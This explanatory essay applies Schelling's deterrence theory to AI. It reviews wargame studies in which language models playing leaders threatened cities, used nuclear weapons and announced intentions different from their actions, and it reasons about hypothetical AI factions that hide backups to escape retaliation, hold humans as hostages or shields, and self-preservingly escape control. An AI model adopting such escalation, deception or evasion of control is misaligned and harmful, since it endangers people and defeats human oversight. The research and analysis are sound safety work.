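Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis with one cause removed, which they can't do with a historical one. They have begun to run such simulations with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, playing national leaders. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), describes wargames in which all five models escalated. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some justified their choices by appealing to deterrence.

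Kenneth Payne published a much more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Its title echoes Schelling's book. Payne teaches strategy at King's College London and is not the Keith Payne who argues for missile defence.

### Payne's tournament

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable leader.

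The 21 games drew their conflicts from seven scenarios, including a test of alliances, a race for rare minerals and a warning that the enemy was about to launch. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models received only verbal descriptions of the options, while Payne's program used the options' numerical values to keep score.

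| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear moves | From a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical strike on a military target |
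| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centres |

The six remaining options fall between 125 and 1000.

### How often the other side backed down

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. They de-escalated after 18 percent of the actions at or above the tactical threshold, the point at which a side uses a nuclear weapon. An appendix lists 4 retreats in 28 cases, or 14 percent, for what seems to be the same threshold. Payne doesn't explain the difference, but one more retreat among the 28 would raise 14 percent to 18.

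Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" did about as well. Of the 285 made, 77, or 27 percent, were followed by a de-escalation on the next turn. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which happened 45 times.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he mostly measured what Schelling calls compellence, or whether threats made opponents back down. If Alpha threatens to retaliate against nuclear use and Beta continues only its conventional attack, the threat may have worked. Payne still counts it as a failure because Beta did not de-escalate. He also does not report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves, so it's hard to know whether a 25 percent de-escalation rate after nuclear threats is low. Pauly's success rates for real American threats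 are in a similar range.

Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, the program also scored a threat against cities as if it were only a threat against military forces. To get full credit for holding the enemy's cities hostage, a player had to use a nuclear weapon or wait for the opponent to use one.

Nuclear weapons did little for a player that nobody expected to use them. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' nuclear power and still lost every game against the other models. Its opponents had learned that it would announce restraint and then act accordingly. In terms of the deterrence condition, its arsenal let it threaten a large loss (L), but its conduct kept its opponents' estimate of the probability that it would inflict that loss (p) low.

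The models also gave little assurance. To imitate accidents and unauthorised launches, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three rungs higher. It notified only the side whose action had changed. These accidents occurred on 46 turns in 18 of the games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but no model ever explained that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

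### Threats to cities

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached strategic threats. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

Claude threatened cities in 64 percent of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36 percent and Gemini in 29 percent. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

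Claude stopped at threats, explaining that the threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons." That explanation could serve as a summary of Schelling on the power to hurt. Gemini more bluntly threatened a full launch against Alpha's population centres and added that "we either win together or perish together."

GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians in this way. When it chose the tactical campaign, it described the strikes as "explicitly avoiding population centers". The accident rule then turned the strikes into an attack on population centres despite the model's choice of targets.

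In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account for his university, Payne writes that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although they had been reminded of its consequences. Most of them discussed nuclear use as a means to an end. In the passages he quotes, they expressed worry about losing territory, credibility and power, but hardly mentioned their own citizens. Claude, playing a declining hegemon, expressed fear of a disaster that would end "my personal legacy and the state's global dominance." In the formula that splits a leader's loss into w × H and R, these fears belong to R.

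Players threatened cities in three-quarters of the games but deliberately attacked them in only one game. The threat of retaliation against their own cities may have restrained them. They may also have held back because training had made the models reluctant to order mass killing, or because two simultaneous strategic attacks would have ended the game in mutual destruction. The absence of nuclear war in the real world also has more than one possible explanation.

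### What the rules rewarded

Payne's program awarded territory to whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. In one game Claude played itself, and one copy was nearly four points behind when five points was enough for a knockout. The trailing copy won the game on that turn by threatening cities while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat. The scoring rules covered territory and military forces but did not count civilian deaths, so a player who wanted to win had a strong incentive to escalate and was not instructed to consider the harm to civilians.

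A knockout also ended the game at once, so a sufficiently large strike removed the victim's chance to retaliate, on which Schelling's bargain depends.

In the scenario in which Gemini attacked cities, the briefing told both players that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. This gave each player little reason to fear retaliation and a strong reason to strike first, so Schelling would have expected an attack. The result shows that Gemini acted on the briefing, which is not evidence against deterrence between states that can both retaliate.

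Deadlines had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, where its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. On the last turn of the mineral race, when it was behind, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." The threat of defeat cannot deter a player who is sure to lose by holding back. If a strike leaves a 50 percent chance of defeat, for example, striking halves the player's expected loss.

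An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects mainly to the accident rule. Accidents could only make actions more escalatory, and they caused two of the three strategic wars. The critique also points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11 percent of its actions, while much of the press coverage focused on the 95 percent of games in which such use occurred. Both figures are correct, because a long game gives each side many chances to reach that level at least once.

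These are good objections to the headlines and to Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to fight a strategic war. They are weaker against his finding that players answered escalation with escalation, although the scoring gave the players a reason to do so.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models with many single questions instead of a few long games. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by filling in different countries and adding or removing sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

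Half of the scenarios (76) concern escalation. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to advise the country on whether to respond with no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rest of the benchmark covers arms control, stopping other countries from getting the bomb, and deciding whether to build one.

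Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models suggested nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory software that suggests threats this often could help normalize them.

The models also often answered the same prompt differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use about 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that called the situation an existential threat and mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage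 points.

The benchmark can't show whether a threat restrains an opponent, because no opponent responds. But it does show how much Payne's results depend on his game, since both studies used GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also included GPT-5.2 among nine models asked to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible.

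| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis with an armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with defeat at a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One policy question, no score | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, unarmed rival | 93–100% of answers |

Games and single answers are different units, but that can't explain a gap this large. The model's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on whether the prompt presented a policy decision or a game to win, so researchers couldn't measure it as a fixed trait.

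Touchent's test is the closest parallel to the wars in which a nuclear power faced an opponent who couldn't retaliate. Real governments held back in those wars, while five of the nine models launched almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, launching in 12 of 30 runs when it was already winning and reasoned in English. It launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning mentioned moral concerns such as civilians or genocide, but in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The prompt did not mention civilians. When Touchent gave the same prompt in Japanese, the model never launched. Moral language and restraint were clearly correlated, but he can't show that the language caused the restraint, since the model produced both together.

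### What a simulated crisis can show

A simulation can reveal that a model behaves dangerously under some conditions, such as a deadline, which is worth knowing before a government uses it for advice. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) thinks open-ended wargames should be used for now to expose such failures, since good behaviour in a game doesn't establish that a model is safe to consult in a real crisis. Scale AI likewise says in its 3 December announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

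Simulations are weak evidence about Schelling's theory, because hostages deter only someone with something to lose, and a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. The most it could lose in Payne's tournament was the game. Human players in a wargame don't lose a city either, but they may imagine losing their own. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran human players through the same scenarios, so we can't conclude from their results that models are more warlike than people.

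Payne says some of Gemini's remarks about the uses of unpredictability could have come straight from *Arms and Influence*, and he counts such reasoning as support for Schelling. But Schelling's books, and many discussions of them, are the kind of text that models learn from, so a model that repeats his reasoning isn't independent evidence for it.

Payne anticipates part of this objection, arguing that if Cold War texts had dictated the outcome, all three models would have behaved alike, and they didn't. Their differences show that they weren't all reproducing a single line of reasoning, but their reasons could still have come from their training texts, since strategists who had all read Schelling also disagreed with one another. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what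 makes models escalate.

Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested, and researchers have since tested several of them, though not in his tournament. The benchmark included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Touchent used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), the most recent test, is an informal one from November with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and models from four other companies. In one scenario, an enemy is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and the player can prevent this only with a strike that will kill 1,000 enemy civilians.

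Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Fitoussi then had it play both sides of the same confrontation. As the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, and as China, it never struck the United States, even to save 1,000 Chinese. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5. A few dozen runs of one scenario don't prove much, but Sonnet's choices suggest that telling a model to lead a country doesn't give it a leader's attachment to that country's people. That limits what we can learn from these games about human governments, and about AI systems with aims of their own.

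## Where the argument applies to groups of AI systems

In Schelling's junction example, a driver who relies on the threat of a collision has to hope that the other driver values his car or his limbs, sees him coming, and controls his own car. Schelling adds that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

An *AI faction* is a group of AI systems that act together for aims of their own, in rivalry with other such groups. Such factions are still hypothetical. Unlike an unmanned car, which has nothing to lose, a faction might have a good deal to lose, because an attack could set back whatever it is trying to do. Here a faction "values" something if it will give up other things to protect it, whether or not it feels anything. The four cases below, with their numbers, are this reference's own inference from Schelling's argument, which concerned only human beings.

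The cases use the deterrence condition, with the loss L again equal to w × H + R. Here H is the harm to humans, w is the weight a faction gives to that harm, and R is the harm to everything else the faction values. As before, G is 20, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so a threat works only if L is more than 25. H is 100 in every case.

### Neither faction values humans

If w is 0 for both factions, neither can deter the other by threatening people. Humans would not be hostages, so they would lose the protection that hostages have. Neither faction would have Schelling's reason for sparing cities during a war, and either might destroy Chicago to hit a power station.

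The factions would have to threaten each other's computing hardware, the AI systems themselves, or whatever their goals depend on. Suppose R is 30, with 10 for the lost hardware and 20 for the lost systems and everything they have learned. The threat then adds 24 to the expected loss from an attack, which is enough to deter it.

But software is easy to copy. If a faction hides a backup that its rival can't find, with enough hardware to run it, R falls to 10. The threat then adds only 8, and the faction attacks. Even a backup with a one-in-four chance of surviving cuts the expected loss of the systems from 20 to 15, which is enough to end deterrence. Three separate backups would provide that chance even if the rival had a 90 percent chance of finding each one. A human government can't restore its dead from a copy, though it can move people into shelters before an attack.

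Backups have limits too. A copy that nobody runs achieves nothing, so a faction that expected its rival to control every large data centre after the war would still have a lot to lose. Backups also don't protect goals that lie outside the computer. If a faction aimed to build and run as many telescopes as possible, its rival could threaten the telescopes.

As a hostage, hardware also has the weakness of the king's beautiful daughter in Williamson's example, because a captor might value a data centre as much as its owner does. A rival that can seize hardware therefore has a motive to invent a pretext for doing so. If the owner expects to lose the hardware anyway, q rises and the threat weakens.

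### Only one faction values humans

Suppose one faction gives human losses their full weight and the other gives them none, and both have safe backups. The indifferent faction can threaten people as well as hardware, which adds 88 to the caring faction's expected loss. The caring faction can threaten only hardware, which adds 8 to the indifferent faction's. Hippias was in the caring faction's position when his enemies held the children and he held nobody. The indifferent faction could go beyond deterrence and demand the caring faction's data centres.

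The people would be third-party hostages, belonging to neither faction and making none of the decisions. The indifferent faction would threaten them only because its rival cared about them, and it would have some reason to keep them alive while they were useful. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, notes that failures of cooperation may be especially harmful when threats are involved and the agents represent human values. A designer could remove this leverage by building systems that care less about people, but the people would lose more than they gained.

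The indifferent faction could also use humans as shields. Schelling mentions reports that North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners of war near strategic targets to discourage bombing. A faction could put its data centres in cities for the same reason. If its rival then hesitated to retaliate and p fell to 0.5, the threat would add only 12 even for a faction with no backups.

### Each faction values different people

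Suppose two countries each built AI systems to protect their own citizens, and the systems later formed factions that no government controlled. Each faction could threaten the people the other valued. Even if both had safe backups, this threat would add 88 to each faction's expected loss. This case is the closest match to Schelling's standoff, with the populations as hostages and hidden systems as the submarines. The factions wouldn't need to be greatly devoted to their people, since a faction with safe backups has enough to lose if it gives human deaths a little over 15 percent of their full weight.

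The analogy is imperfect because a president who cares little for his citizens may still fear what the survivors would do to him, while an AI faction that needs nothing from its people is restrained only by its attachment to them. Designers would have to make that attachment last. In an earlier example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 protected Americans even when playing China, which suggests that assigning a system to a country is not enough to create it.

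It must also be possible to harm one population without harming the other. If a faction threatens to release a disease that would spread everywhere, carrying out the threat would also endanger the people it wants to protect. If both factions valued all humans equally, each would have reason to doubt the other's threats against humans, though neither would be eager to start a war that killed people.

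### A faction that needs people

A faction might be indifferent to humans but still need them to run power stations, make chips or give orders that other people obey. Human deaths would then count in R. If a faction has safe backups and values its hardware at 10 and human labour at 20, a threat to both adds 24, which deters it.

This protects only useful people. Schelling quotes Caesar's account of the siege of Alesia in 52 BC, where the Gauls expelled everyone too old or infirm to fight, and Caesar refused to take them in. A faction that needed engineers would lose nothing if pensioners died. The protection could also be temporary, because with these numbers the threat stops working once machines can do a quarter of the work.

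If both factions depended on the same workers, killing them would hurt the attacker too. This would make the workers safer, but less useful as hostages to either faction.

| Faction under threat | w | R | Extra expected loss | Result when the gain is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values no humans, has no backups | 0 | 30 | 24 | Deters |
| Values no humans, has safe backups | 0 | 10 | 8 | Fails |
| Values the threatened people, has safe backups | 1 | 10 | 88 | Deters |
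| Needs human workers, has safe backups | 0 | 30 | 24 | Deters |
| The same, after machines take over half the work | 0 | 20 | 16 | Fails |

### When the weapon is also the hostage

Schelling's rule of protecting missiles and exposing people works only because missiles and people are separate. An AI faction that values only its own systems would fight with the same systems and data centres it feared losing. If it left them exposed, a first strike could disarm it. If it hid enough of them to retaliate, they would also serve as backups, and its rival would have little left to threaten. Two factions that both did this could retaliate, but neither would be much deterred.

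This is also an inference, but it is the strongest reason to doubt that the standoff would hold between factions indifferent to humans. A faction could try to escape the problem by hiding only a weapon and a simple program to fire it, with no copy of its main systems. But its rival would have to believe that there was no hidden copy, and it is very hard to prove that a file doesn't exist. Factions that value people, or objects such as telescopes, can hide their systems and still have something exposed to attack.

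Deterrence also requires each side to control its own actions, as Schelling's driver had to control his car. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, imagines AI combatants ranging from one powerful agent to a swarm of identical agents or a government of different ones. In a loose coalition, a member that doesn't value what the rival is threatening might attack on its own. Identical copies might stay united more easily, but the same false alarm would probably fool all of them.

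### Knowing and trusting a rival

Each faction would have to know what the other valued. Governments can make a fair guess about each other, since nearly everyone values their own life and family, but an AI system might value something nobody would think of. Goldstein, a philosopher who writes about war between AI and humanity, points out that developers train AI systems without specifying how they will pursue their goals, and that the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

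He shows how such disagreements can cause wars. Suppose two sides dispute some resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. If both think the chances of winning are even, each expects 40 percent of the original total from fighting, and many peaceful divisions would give both more. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent, and no division can give both that much. Two AI factions built in similar ways might disagree less about their chances than humans and AIs would.

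AI systems might also be able to read each other's code. Clifton describes a program by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that plays a prisoner's dilemma once. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays the opponent otherwise, so two copies cooperate without hostages. But each faction would have to know that the code it was reading was the code that controlled the weapons.

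A faction of AI systems that valued humans might not want anyone to read its code. If a rival that didn't care about humans learned that the faction did, it could coerce the faction by threatening them. But if the faction hid that it valued humans, it couldn't exchange hostages with a rival that valued them too. The faction might not know which kind of rival it faced.

Assurance could be harder still. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a promise worth keeping today may not be after a large gain in power, and that the intentions behind it may change. Both problems seem worse for AI factions, because a new version of a system could be much more capable and have different aims.

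If a faction thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will attack later no matter what the faction does, a threat to an R of 30 adds only 12. The same doubt matters less when the factions also value people, because a threatened loss of 110 still adds 44. Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, which would weaken any AI that accepted it.

Patell and Guest suggest steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, and AI systems might be unusually good at taking them. A faction that could modify its own code, and prove that it had, could make more credible promises than any king, and could make threats credible in the same way. Clifton worries about commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does, and both may end up having to carry out their threats. Credible threats also didn't prevent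 escalation in the simulated crises, where Payne found that the pair of models with the most credible threats reached nuclear use by turn 4.

### An AI that nobody controls

In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would share the necessary incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might have little effect, and they conclude that the threat of retaliation can't coerce it.

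The paper's conclusion is too strong for the AI it describes. A self-preserving AI has at least one thing to lose, and one that can manipulate people can presumably understand a threat. The paper's point about copying is much better. If nobody can find all the copies, retaliation is unlikely to destroy the AI, and each surviving copy reduces what it stands to lose. Deterrence might therefore be possible early on and fail later, which supports the paper's call for monitoring and for preparing response teams.

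They also warn that AI could make attacks hard to trace. An attacker that expects to escape blame sees little chance of being punished if it attacks (a low p). If several factions were active and the victim might blame the wrong one, those that held back would face a higher chance of being punished anyway (a higher q).

Goldstein takes bargaining with AI more seriously, but only for systems about as powerful as humans. He thinks a vastly stronger AI would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. He worries that the two sides would have no obvious limits to agree on. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. He suggests measures such as giving AI systems territory, so that the two sides would have more in common. Territory might also give the AI systems something to lose, but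 they could use it to become stronger.

### Threatening data centres instead of cities

Most of the recent debate about deterrence and AI concerns human governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which states sabotage the project of any rival that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may arrive at something like this by default, using methods that range from cyberattacks to destroying data centres.

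The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is different. Schelling's threat adds a terrible loss to an attack without reducing the gain, while sabotage mostly removes the gain. Actual sabotage is brute force against a project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare the scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say it doesn't depend on retaliation. The populations aren't meant to be hostages, and Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built away from cities.

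Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the project is worth 20 and having it wrecked is 5 worse than giving it up. The threat of sabotage then deters the state only if sabotage works more than 80 percent of the time. If finishing is worth 100, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time.

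The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of such AI, doubts that sabotage is that reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could restore a damaged model from its last saved version, much as a faction could restore itself from a backup. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries but did not stop either of them.

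Rivals would also have to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at large numbers of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI replies that progress toward that threshold is gradual and would be hard for a foreign government to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections, but MIRI notes that a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar objection, and Wildeford is just as sceptical of the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

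Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that threats could still slow a determined rival and steer it toward safer methods. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the risk of war, but a weaker one to doubts about whether the threat would deter anyone.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hendrycks and Khoja,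 by contrast, want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Schelling's rule about protecting weapons and exposing hostages doesn't settle this disagreement, because a data centre could be either a weapon or a hostage. Protecting a data centre is stabilising if a country needs it to defend itself, but if the data centre is about to give one country the power to disarm all the others, its vulnerability may reassure them.

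MAIM could also affect what kind of AI states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect it to work only for a time, since better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Meanwhile, states might train their systems to police and prevail over rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how large this effect would be, because states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway. But if it were large, MAIM could make hostile AI factions more likely, even though it is meant to control AI projects.

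### Making AI systems harder to extort

Clifton describes a simple extortion game. If the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. With no threat, both get 0. A target that is certain to refuse is safe, because the threatener would lose 2 by threatening it. But a threatener that is certain to carry out its threat can make the target give in, so each side has a reason to commit itself first.

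One response is to make less extreme commitments. Two factions disputing a prize could each promise to carry out a threat only if the other refused a particular division of the prize. They would avoid disaster if they chose the same division, but Clifton admits that the scheme could fail if they used different rules to choose the division.

Two factions could also replace a fight with a lottery. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one faction has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 5. War is worth 7 to the stronger faction and 3 to the weaker one. A lottery with the same odds is worth 12 and 8. For this to work, both factions have to trust the estimate of who would win, and the loser has to accept the result.

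Clifton's most unusual proposal, which he credits to earlier work by Baumann, is the surrogate goal. A faction that values humans would start acting as if it also cared about something worthless, such as a particular metal sphere. The sphere would have to be slightly easier to threaten than people, so that extortionists would choose it. If the faction refuses one threat in five, it loses an average of 6 per threat in the original game. With the surrogate, it loses an average of 4, because nobody dies when it refuses. It still has to give in to the other four in five, or the threatener will go back to threatening people.

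In principle, two factions could exchange such hostages without involving humans, though this goes beyond Clifton's proposal. Each would have to be sure that the other would give up an attack to save its sphere. If a faction only pretended to care about its sphere, threatening the sphere would not deter it. A sphere also would not protect anyone from a faction that killed people because they were in its way, rather than to influence someone.
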